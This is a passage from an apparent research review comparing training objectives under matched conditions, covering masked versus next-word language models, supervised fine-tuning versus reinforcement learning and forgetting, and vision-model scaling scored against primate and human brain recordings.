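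Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also switched objectives partway through training while keeping the total number of steps fixed. Models trained on next-word prediction for the first quarter of the steps and masked-word prediction for the rest reliably beat models trained on masked-word prediction alone. This shows that the order of objectives can matter as well as the choice between them. It doesn't show that next-word prediction is the better objective, since masked-word training alone generally beat next-word training alone.

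These scores also depend on the test. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with two-way attention. The pure next-word models therefore had to adapt to a new form of attention and a new task at the same time, which may account for some of their disadvantage.

Wang and colleagues found that switching a next-word model to two-way attention helped only when the switch came while the model was still learning to predict words. They trained one model on 219 billion tokens of next-word prediction, then switched it to two-way attention for the final training on prompts, which made no meaningful difference. A second model, trained on the same total number of tokens, did clearly better. It had 168 billion tokens of next-word prediction followed by 51 billion of masked-word prediction with two-way attention.

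### Representations inside the models

The Ettin results describe the models' performance, and models can perform alike even when their representations differ. In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) trained a model to predict both masked words and the representations of hidden parts of the text. Simple classifiers worked about equally well on representations from this combined model and from an ordinary masked-word model, but the combined model's representations were spread more evenly.

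In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) made an early matched comparison of representations. They trained six-layer networks on next-word prediction, masked-word prediction and translation, using the same English sentences and starting weights. They repeated the experiment with other starting weights and datasets. Using a measure based on canonical correlations, they found that representations differed much more between objectives than between runs with the same objective.

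To find out what the layers represented, Voita and colleagues collected millions of vectors for 1,000 common tokens and sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters. They then calculated the mutual information between the token t and its cluster c:

I = Σ p(t, c) log [ p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c)) ],

where the sum runs over all tokens and clusters. The result is zero if knowing the cluster gives no information about the token, and higher the more precisely the cluster identifies it.

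Information about the current token fell steadily from layer to layer in the next-word model, but in the masked-word model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Part of this difference arises because the masked-word model's top layer has to predict the current token, while the next-word model's has to predict the next one. The lower layers are more informative about how each model uses context. In the masked-word model, the vectors in these layers came to reflect neighbouring words and lost some information about the token itself.

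These models still differed in attention and training time. The masked-word model trained for a million steps, while the others trained until they stopped improving. Voita and colleagues found that the masked-word model's representations were closer to the translation model's than to the next-word model's. They offered two possible reasons, which the experiment can't separate: masked-word prediction and translation both have access to the whole sentence, and both concern the current word.

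### A detour through next-word prediction

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, May 2026) compares two models that have the same attention by the end of training. Both started as copies of a masked-word model trained on general French text and were trained further on 10 billion tokens of medical text. One copy continued with masked-word prediction, while the other switched to next-word prediction with one-way attention. Both then had 1 billion tokens of masked-word training with two-way attention, so the final models differed only in the objective and attention used in the earlier medical training.

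Across eight French medical tasks, the copy that took the detour averaged 61.6 and the other 58.9. The gain was smaller in a larger French model (1.2 points) and in English (0.3 to 0.8). The researchers suggest that the English model gained less because it had probably already been trained on medical text.

They then compared the two copies layer by layer with linear CKA, using a second masked-word run with another seed as a control. For each layer they calculated

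ratio = (1 − CKA between detour and masked-word run 1) / (1 − CKA between masked-word runs 2 and 1).

A ratio of 1 means that the detour changed the layer no more than a new seed did. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in the first eight of the 22 layers and close to 1 in the middle and upper layers. The contrast was much smaller when averaged over all layers, with a difference of 56.5 per cent between objectives and 49.7 per cent between seeds. The effect on the lower layers also lasted. The overall difference changed by only 0.6 percentage points over 8 billion further tokens of masked-word training.

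This pattern differs from the one in image classifiers, where changing the loss mainly affected the last layers. One reason may be that the two language models finished training on the same objective, so their upper layers had the same final task. The control also makes changes in lower layers easier to detect, since seeds affect those layers less.

To test whether the lower layers mattered for performance, Touchent and de la Clergerie kept some layers fixed during the next-word stage. With the first eight fixed, the average score fell from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the 58.9 of the model without the detour. With the next seven fixed instead, it was 61.2. The gain therefore depended on changes in the early layers during training. But all three freezing experiments used the detour. Fixing the early layers in a model trained only on masked words would show how much of the drop in score comes from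 having fewer layers to train.

Copying the early layers of the finished detour model into the masked-word model did not transfer the benefit. On one diagnosis task, it lowered the score from 32.8 to 31.9, while the full detour model scored 39.9. Copying the middle layers raised the score to 35.3. The early layers had to change for the detour to help, but the changed layers helped only when combined with later layers that had adapted to them.

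Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the early-layer changes to the larger number of tokens scored in next-word prediction. But attention was also one-way during the detour, and the one-way attention could have caused some or all of the changes. A next-word detour scored on only 30 per cent of its tokens would help separate these explanations, as would a masked-word detour with one-way attention.

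Touchent and de la Clergerie also tried the reverse detour with Gemma-3, a next-word model from Google, and it left a much smaller difference, 26.3 per cent compared with 67.2 per cent for the larger French model. The two models also differ in design, language and earlier training, so the comparison is unmatched. They call for a test on masked-word and next-word models from the same family, and Ettin's pairs could provide those models.

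## Supervised fine-tuning versus reinforcement learning from one base model

The two French medical models began as copies of one trained network, called the base model. Much research on the later stages of language-model training works this way, because training an existing model further costs far less than training a new one. Researchers usually train the base model further with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

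Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. For a question x with a given answer y*, it lowers −log π(y* | x), where π(y* | x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. This is the next-token loss, summed over the answer's tokens.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no given answers, only a way of scoring them. The model writes an answer y, a program scores it, and training lowers

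loss = −A(x, y) log π(y | x).

A is the advantage, which is the answer's score minus the average score of all the model's answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25, so the advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. GRPO, the method used in most of the studies below, computes the advantage this way but usually also divides it by the spread of the scores. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whereas SFT would still teach it the given answer.

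### A common origin

Two networks trained from different random weights can only be compared with each other. Two networks trained from one base model can also be compared with the base, which gives each objective its own measure of change:

shift = distance between the trained model's activity and the base model's activity on the same inputs.

The supervised fine-tuned and RL-trained networks start from the same pretrained weights, so they don't differ in pretraining seed. Their units also largely correspond, so a researcher can subtract activity unit by unit, which would make no sense for networks that started from different weights. Some randomness remains in the order of the examples and, for RL, in the answers the model samples.

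Equal shifts from the base model don't imply equal representations, since two models can move the same distance in different directions. A general claim about the objectives needs comparisons from several base models.

### One set of maths problems, two objectives

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with an unmatched comparison of more than 20 public models given extra training in reasoning. Those trained with RL generally kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with SFT often lost some.

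They then ran a controlled study with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. One SFT model learned from solutions in which the larger model reasoned at length first ("thinking" mode), and another learned from solutions without this reasoning. The RL model received only the problems and a score for a correct final answer.

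To measure internal change, Huan and colleagues reduced each layer's activity to its two main directions of variation (its principal components), averaged over inputs and layers, and took the distance from the base model's average. "Other tasks" here means four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation:

| Model | Maths accuracy | Accuracy on other tasks | Shift, maths | Shift, other tasks |
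|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7 | 45.7 | – | – |
| SFT, no thinking | 32.3 | 29.0 | 21.4 | 113.7 |
| SFT, thinking | 49.8 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 38.2 |
| RL | 53.8 | 53.2 | 8.5 | 36.9 |

The RL model's activity shifted least, and Huan and colleagues conclude that RL preserves the model's internal structure. The last column supports this less strongly than the maths column. On the other tasks, the thinking SFT model shifted barely more than the RL model but scored 32 points lower. The SFT model without thinking shifted three times as far as the thinking SFT model, yet scored higher. The size of the shift therefore doesn't explain the loss of accuracy.

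The measure also captures only how far the average activity moves. If training added the same offset to the activity for every input, the shift could be large while linear CKA, which ignores such offsets, stayed at 1.

Changes in the models' output were clearer. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ].

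On maths problems, the divergence from the base model was 0.372 for the SFT model without thinking and 0.084 for the RL model. On instruction-following, it was 0.283 for the same SFT model and 0.019 for the RL model. The researchers also checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model wrote. The rank changed by an average of 10.6 places for the SFT model and 0.98 for the RL model.

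In one example, the models were asked to write a resignation email. The base model would have ranked 14 of the RL model's tokens differently, against 158 of an SFT model's. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a longer answer has more tokens that can change rank. But the SFT model's 158 tokens included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are typical of a model reasoning aloud. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why picking up a style like this could do harm. In a simple classifier that outputs one token, SFT can disrupt earlier learning even when all the answers it trains on are correct, because it fits their style as well as their meaning.

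SFT used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the 10⁻⁶ used for RL. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, which alone may have moved the SFT models further from the base. Using the same rate for both might still suit one objective better, as with the Ettin pairs. The researchers did align the length of training. SFT made about 138 updates (47,000 × 1.5 / 512), and RL ran for 140 steps, though each step contained several smaller updates.

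### An objective that writes its own data

Even with equal recipes, the two models would have trained on different text. They share the questions, but the SFT model trains on a teacher's answers, while the RL model trains on answers it generates during training. In the notation R = F(D, A, O, H, s), the objective O therefore determines part of the data D, and under RL that part changes with every update.

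Ordinary SFT and ordinary RL differ in both their training text and their loss, so a comparison between them includes the effects of both. To find out which is responsible for a difference, researchers need hybrids, such as SFT on the model's own answers.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, built such hybrids. They identified two differences between SFT and RL: RL uses the model's own current outputs, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Four methods cover the combinations:

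| Source of the answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current outputs | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Text fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers an advantage of 1 and wrong answers an advantage of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the correct answers the model has just generated. SimPO raises the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one, and both answers come from outside the model.

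The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions with GRPO, 1–0 Reinforce, SimPO and SFT, and tested each resulting model on unrelated benchmarks. 1–0 Reinforce kept the model's earlier abilities, as GRPO did, while SimPO behaved like SFT. At least in this test, retention therefore seemed to depend on the source of the training answers rather than on whether they included wrong ones. However, SimPO and GRPO also use different loss formulas, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

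Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on text that is both its own and fresh. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested these two properties separately with Llama and Qwen models. Models still forgot a great deal when trained on answers they had written before training began, but forgot little or nothing when they wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Forgetting also mostly stayed low when the researchers removed GRPO's penalty for departing from the base model or, in other runs, its advantage estimate. They conclude that fresh text is the main reason RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

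### Why a model's own answers might keep it close

Shenfeld and colleagues explain their result by the distance between the trained model and the base. Suppose the base model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.2. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the others gives 0.75 and 0.25. Of all the distributions that are always right, this one has the smallest divergence from the base, with KL(new‖base) = log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92. A dataset that contained only the second right answer would pull the model towards a distribution that is also always right but has a divergence of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30.

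Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with right-or-wrong scores ends at the closest solution. Real networks don't meet those conditions exactly, so the researchers also tested the idea in a small network that they could train to completion. They first trained it on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit. RL could settle on any acceptable labels, while one version of SFT had to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

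When the researchers plotted how much the networks forgot of the clothing task against KL(base‖trained) on the digit task, the results from every training method followed a single curve. That curve explained 96 per cent of the variance in forgetting, and a similar curve explained 71 per cent in their language models.

Two further tests kept the SFT loss and changed only the answers. SFT forgot less than RL when the answers were chosen to be correct and as close as possible to the base model's own, and it matched RL when the answers came from a network already trained by RL. So the SFT loss doesn't by itself cause the extra forgetting, and a comparison of SFT with RL depends heavily on where SFT's answers come from. In a related case, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on worked solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT than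 in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B.

Chen and colleagues found that the KL rule did not always hold in their experiments. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a reason: divergence on the old task bounds forgetting, and staying close to the base on the new task protects the old one only if the two tasks' data are similar.

### The learning rate

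In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenged the idea that SFT forgets because its text comes from outside. They reran several of Chen and colleagues' experiments with three seeds each, then lowered SFT's learning rate to a fifth or a tenth and used smaller batches. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on five other tasks, in percentage points:

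| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, new settings | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the first row, the new settings removed the forgetting and also improved the new task. In the other rows they removed most of the forgetting, though with the 1-billion-parameter model, RL still did better on general knowledge and retained more in both rows. The comparison somewhat favours SFT, because Joshi and colleagues adjusted SFT's settings but ran GRPO only with settings meant to reproduce the earlier work.

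Chen and colleagues had also tried a low learning rate and found that SFT then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. But in that test they trained the model on its own answers. Joshi and colleagues used answers from a stronger model, and their smaller batches gave four to eight times as many updates per pass.

More updates are therefore not harmful in themselves, but they can be at a fixed learning rate. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), stopping SFT after 100 steps instead of 200 raised the score by 11.6 points on a visual maths benchmark outside the training data.

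Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with a range of learning rates, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL. They compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on new and old tasks, and RL's were better. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO only on Chen and colleagues' tasks, so both results may be right for their own models and data.

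A more tightly controlled experiment varied the source of the text and the learning rate separately. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained a small Llama model to match a larger one's next-token probabilities on text written by either the small or the large model. All runs had 150 updates, with three seeds per setting. Average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, but at 5 × 10⁻⁵ it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the text.

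This is strong evidence that training a model on its own text doesn't always protect it from forgetting. It is weaker evidence about RL, because in every run a teacher supplied target probabilities for every token, while RL gives one score for a whole answer. However, models trained on their own text did better on harder versions of an arithmetic task.

### Forgetting and internal change

Most of these experiments measured test scores, and a lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost the ability being tested. In Huan and colleagues' study, the thinking SFT model scored 2.3 per cent on a test of spotting false statements. Guessing between two answers would give about 50 per cent, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that, at the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written response,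 but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the internal activity of the base model and its trained versions on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training tasks. They measured similarity with a form of CKA that counts only close neighbours. The RL model scored 0.94 against the base and the SFT model 0.56, although the two were about equally accurate on the new task.

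The learning rate might explain this gap, though pretraining and a difference in accuracy cannot. In the first row of the Llama table, two SFT models score within three points of each other on the new task, but one lost 33 points elsewhere and the other lost nothing. A similarity of 0.56 may be typical only of SFT models like the one that lost 33 points. Computing the similarity for all three models in that row would test this. If the SFT model with the new settings scored near 0.94, the gap would be due more to the training settings than to the objective.

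*PRISM* (2026) also found that RL can leave representations almost unchanged. In three language models, linear CKA between each model before and after RL was above 0.998. An earlier stage of further training had changed the models more, but the two stages differ in more than their objective. Linear CKA depends mostly on the directions of largest variance, so it can miss small changes that affect behaviour.

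Internal change and forgetting are related, but neither is a reliable measure of the other. In the network trained on digits and clothes, change in activity explained only 52 to 55 per cent of the variance in forgetting. SFT and RL followed different curves, so the same amount of internal change went with different amounts of forgetting under the two methods.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, found a closer relationship between behaviour and representations by looking at particular concepts. They trained four models on maths and programming, and tracked the directions in the models' activity that correspond to concepts such as refusing a request or flattering the user. SFT changed the models' behaviour by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 15 measures, and RL by 1.5. Larger changes in behaviour went with larger changes in the corresponding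 directions, with correlations as high as 0.95. This doesn't show that one caused the other, since more aggressive training could increase both. During SFT, some behaviours partly returned to their original level while the model's activity kept moving away from the base model's, so a model can partly recover a behaviour without recovering the original representation.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) identified 297 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, that a Qwen base model needs for chemistry questions. These were about 52 per cent of all its heads. The SFT model still used 52 per cent of the 297 and the RL model 68 per cent, even though the RL model's output had diverged further from the base model's. However, RL training started from the SFT model, so the two models were not separate branches from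 the base.

Some overlap would also arise by chance. The SFT model used about 265 heads, or 46 per cent of the total, so a random choice of 265 would include about 46 per cent of the base model's heads. The observed 52 per cent is only slightly higher. For the RL model, chance would give 51 per cent, and the observed overlap is 17 points higher. Repeating the search on the base model with another seed would show how much overlap to expect when the model hasn't changed.

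## Varying data, size and architecture against the same brain recordings

In the fine-tuning studies, the learning rate sometimes mattered more than the objective. Other factors that a matched comparison holds fixed, such as the training images or the size of the network, might also matter more than the objective. Researchers can check this by scoring networks of any design against the same brain recordings and seeing how much each factor changes the score.

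### Matched groups among 224 models

In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) made controlled comparisons within a collection of 224 vision models. For example, they compared convolutional networks with transformers, and used the SLIP family of models to compare purely visual contrastive learning with image-text training.

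They used both linear predictivity, which took more than 1.8 billion regressions (about 8 million per model), and RSA, which took 50,300 similarity analyses (about 225 per model). Linear predictivity required far more analyses because it needs a separate regression for every voxel, whereas RSA compares a whole region at once.

The training images had the largest and most consistent effect on how well the models predicted brain activity, while the architecture and objective made little difference. *Only Brains Align with Brains* attributes this effect to the variety of the images, but the original finding is only that scores varied most between sets of training images. A varied set may also be larger, or closer to the pictures people saw in the scanner.

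This design takes little effort and covers many models, but its groups can be only as well matched as the available models allow. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) cite the survey as an example of work that relies on models trained in many different ways. They trained their own models instead.

Architecture is hard to isolate even then. Gokce and Schrimpf trained most of their networks with one recipe, but they trained vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, with the original developers' recipes. Groups of public models probably have the same problem, which makes a tie between groups hard to interpret. If convolution raised the score by 0.02 and the transformers' training recipe also raised it by 0.02, the two groups would tie even though architecture and recipe both affected the score.

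Comparisons of training images have a different weakness, because changing a labelled dataset can also change the categories a network learns. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21k learns from more photographs than one trained on ImageNet-1k, but it also learns to distinguish many more categories. Part of the apparent effect of the images could therefore come from this change in the training objective.

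### Eight categories instead of a thousand

A matched experiment on the number of categories makes this explanation less likely. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on ImageNet's photographs with the same architecture and settings, and changed only the labels. They used three seeds for each version.

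To make broad categories, they ran the photographs through an already trained network and found the main directions in which its responses varied. Splitting the photographs at the median along the first direction gives two categories, splitting them again along the second gives four, and n splits give 2ⁿ. With eight categories, a label carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about a photograph, compared with about 10 bits for 1,000 categories.

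Networks trained on as few as eight categories matched high-level visual cortex at least as well as the network trained on 1,000 categories, in both people and macaques. That result comes from representational similarity analysis (RSA), but networks trained on broad categories also reached the 1,000-category network's score with fitted regressions. The number of categories is therefore unlikely to explain much of the effect of training images on brain scores.

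When Mehta and Bonner sorted the photographs into categories by their raw pixels, which mostly reflect properties such as brightness and contrast, the trained networks matched high-level cortex less well than an untrained network did. The architecture, photographs and number of categories were the same, so the choice of categories, which sets the training objective, had a large effect. The near-equality that Conwell and colleagues found applies to objectives that researchers already use because they work well.

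The broad categories came from networks such as CLIP and AlexNet, so they could pass on what those networks had learned, as the semantic labels in Taskonomy did. However, Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends with handmade categories and with broad categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The result therefore does not require knowledge from another network.

The labels also changed the networks more than the brain scores suggest. Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with 4.7 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. Networks trained on eight or more broad categories matched the similarities implied by these judgements substantially better than the 1,000-category network did, and better than CLIP and DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2.

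### Eight DINOv3 networks

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch to vary the training images. Their paper, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, first appeared in 2025 as *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. DINOv3 is self-supervised, so it needs no labels and can learn from satellite photographs or microscope images of cells as easily as from the "human-centred" photographs that people take of their surroundings.

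The researchers compared the networks with fMRI scans of eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They also used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and follows activity much more closely in time, from four people who looked at pictures of objects. They calculated three scores:

- The encoding score is linear predictivity, expressed as a correlation.
- The spatial score is high if later layers best predict regions further from V1.
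- The temporal score is high if later layers best predict later brain activity.

Training length had a large effect. In the biggest network, with 7 billion parameters, the encoding score averaged over voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. These averages are low because they cover much of the cortex, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The average reached half its final value after about 2 per cent of training, or 800 million images. Regions farther from V1, such as prefrontal regions, tended to reach their own halfway points later, with a correlation of 0.91 between halfway point and distance from V1.

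Network size had a smaller effect. These are the encoding scores of four networks trained on the same 1.7 billion photographs:

| Network | Parameters | Encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Each step roughly quadruples the network's size, but the gains shrink from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002. The benefit was greatest in higher regions, such as the prefrontal cortex. The 7-billion-parameter network's score of 0.09 is lower than any in the table, although it is the largest network and was trained the longest. The two sets of averages may therefore come from different voxels or layers, so comparing them directly would be unsafe.

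To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three Large networks on 10 million images each. Training on satellite or cell images improved all three scores, but training on human-centred photographs improved them more. The photographs' advantage appeared in every region studied, including V1.

The advantage of human-centred photographs may come from their resemblance to what people see throughout their lives, or from their resemblance to the test pictures, which were also photographs of everyday scenes and objects. Raugel and colleagues raise the second possibility and suggest recording people's responses to other kinds of image. If the satellite-trained network were the best at predicting responses to satellite pictures, similarity to the test pictures would explain much of the advantage.

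Raugel and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for differences between networks and say they used a Wilcoxon test across participants. With eight participants, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008, so the reported values must come from a test over something more numerous, perhaps voxels. They also can't reflect variation between training runs, because there is only one network for each combination of size and images.

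The spatial score depends partly on how the researchers define the brain's hierarchy. The fully trained 7-billion-parameter network scored about 0.4 when they used distance from V1, but only 0.13 when they used an established map that runs from sensory regions to the most abstract ones. Training raised the score in both cases.

### Data, parameters and computation

Comparing the DINOv3 networks can't cleanly separate the effect of the number of images from other factors. One Large network trained on 1.7 billion human-centred photographs and another on 10 million of them, but the first also processed 4,096 images per step and the second 2,048. At step 400,000, where Raugel and colleagues compare the networks, the first had gone through its collection about once and the second about 82 times.

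Gokce and Schrimpf studied the number of images more systematically. They trained more than 600 networks, mostly to classify images from ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Some networks were trained on all the images, and others on between 1 and 300 per category. The researchers also varied architecture and size. For example, they trained versions of ResNet-18 that ranged from one-sixteenth to four times its usual width.

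They scored each network by how well it predicted recordings from four visual areas in macaques (V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex) and the pattern of mistakes that primates make when recognising objects. They then fitted curves to the scores. For the brain recordings, the curve was

S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16),

where S is the score, with a maximum possible value of 1, and C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the score levels off at 0.48. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the remaining gap by 10^(−0.16), or about 0.69, so it removes about 31 per cent of the gap.

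For behaviour, the curve was S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06), which approaches a perfect score very slowly. Halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation, so the prediction of perfect agreement is an extrapolation far beyond any network in the study.

Adding images helped more than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that adding parameters alone would raise the score to at most 0.44, while adding images would raise it to 0.46 with ImageNet and 0.48 with EcoSet. For ten times the computation, they recommend about five times as many training samples (10^0.7) and twice as many parameters (10^0.3).

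Some of this advantage may come from longer training. Most of the networks made 100 passes through their images, regardless of how many they had. With 512 images per update, a network trained on ten photographs from each ImageNet category made about 2,000 updates, while one trained on the full dataset made about 250,000. Training the first network for 250,000 updates would show how much of the difference comes from the photographs themselves.

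The content of the training images mattered as well as their number. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k scored close to what the curves for ImageNet and EcoSet predicted, but networks trained on the scenes in Places365 scored lower. Training on handwritten digits barely changed the score. All these networks learned to classify, so the differences don't come from a change in the type of supervision, such as from labels to captions.

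The size of a factor's effect therefore depends on the range a study covers. In Konkle and Alvarez's experiments, replacing ImageNet with another varied collection made little difference, but replacing photographs with satellite images or digits is a much greater change. The effect of the objective also depends on the range covered, as the categories made from raw pixels show. Saying that images matter more than objectives makes sense only for a particular set of images and objectives.

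*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the analysis to eight datasets, including macaque electrode recordings and human fMRI, MEG and EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp). Scores levelled off in every type of recording. Architectures differed clearly when training data were scarce, but the gaps shrank as training grew.

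Gokce and colleagues fitted their curves to the networks trained at EPFL, then found that public models, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP, followed the same curves despite their different objectives. This suggests that the objective adds little once training is extensive. But it is a fairly easy test for the biggest models, because the curves are nearly flat at that size and a model only needs to reach the usual plateau.

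### Equal scores from different networks

Networks may also score alike because the measure can't detect their differences. Conwell and colleagues found that many models predicted brain activity equally well even though their representations clearly differed. They suggest that the standard measures may be too flexible.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* found a similar pattern among 47 public models, using brain scans of ten people who watched three-second videos. Meta's self-supervised video model V-JEPA 2 scored highest overall, but CLIP and a model that predicts three-dimensional structure were also among the best. The study calls a model "effectively equivalent" to the best one if its average falls within the 95 per cent confidence interval for the best model's average.

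This rule makes ties likely. Suppose scores range from 0.20 to 0.40 across people because some scans are noisier, and one model scores 0.01 higher than another in every person. The interval around the better model's average would be wide enough to include the other's average, so the two would count as equivalent under the rule despite the consistent difference. Calculating the difference within each person first would reveal it.

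The study also proposes a stricter test. A region in one person's brain predicts some regions in another person's brain better than others, which gives it a characteristic list of scores. A network layer that resembles the region should produce a similar list. These lists were very stable from person to person, but even the top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models that had tied on the ordinary score differed sharply on this test.

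The measure's flexibility can't fully explain the ranking of factors in the 224-model survey, because the same methods detected an effect of the training images. Training objectives could still produce differences that the scores don't reflect.

Changing the mapping from network to brain can also affect scores more than changing the network does. Gokce and colleagues replaced ordinary linear regression with a mapping that uses attention and shares most of its weights across participants. This raised the score on one set of macaque recordings from 0.801 to 0.846, but lowered it on one set of EEG recordings from 0.447 to 0.434. Training a small vision transformer further on brain data raised its average score only from 0.529 to 0.535. Of everything they varied, the amount of brain data used to fit the mapping had the largest effect. To rank factors, researchers therefore need to use the same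 mapping and brain data for all of them.

### Training every combination

Most of the experiments above change one factor at a time. A factorial design instead trains every combination of the factors' levels, so it can reveal interactions that one-factor comparisons miss. The number of runs is

runs = seeds × levels of factor 1 × levels of factor 2 × …

A study might vary three factors with two levels each: images only or images with captions, a small or large dataset, and a small or large network. Testing every combination takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of network, or 24 runs with three seeds each. Changing one factor at a time takes only four kinds of network (a baseline and one variant for each factor), or 12 runs.

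The factorial design also gets more information from each run. To estimate the effect of captions, it compares all 12 runs with captions to all 12 without, while the one-at-a-time design compares three with three. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, and each side of the comparison has n runs, the standard error of the effect is σ√(2/n):

| Design | Runs | Runs on each side | Standard error |
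|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 12 | 3 | 0.82σ |
| Half of the combinations | 12 | 6 | 0.58σ |
| All combinations | 24 | 12 | 0.41σ |

The one-at-a-time design would need 48 runs to match the precision of the full design.

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. To estimate the interaction between captions and dataset size, a researcher subtracts the effect of captions on small data from their effect on large data. Each of those effects is estimated from half the runs, and the subtraction combines their errors, so the standard error is 0.82σ, twice that of a main effect. Detecting an interaction as reliably as a main effect of the same size therefore takes four times as many runs, or 96 here.

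A compromise is to train a suitable half of the combinations, such as one network with only captions, one with only a large dataset, one with only a large size, and one with all three. The estimated effect of captions is then the average score of the first and last networks minus the average score of the other two. Suppose that captions do nothing, but a large dataset and a large network add an extra 0.04 to the score when combined. Only the last network has both, so half of that increase, 0.02, appears as an effect of captions. The design is therefore reliable only if such interactions are small.

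Gokce and Schrimpf have already crossed architecture with training objective on a small scale. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet three times each, with labels, with SimCLR and with DINO, an earlier version of the DINOv3 method. The ResNet's brain score rose at a similar rate with all three. The transformer needed many more training steps to reach the same score with labels than with either self-supervised method, though the scores eventually levelled off at about the same value. How much the objective appears to matter therefore depends on which architecture researchers train and for how long.

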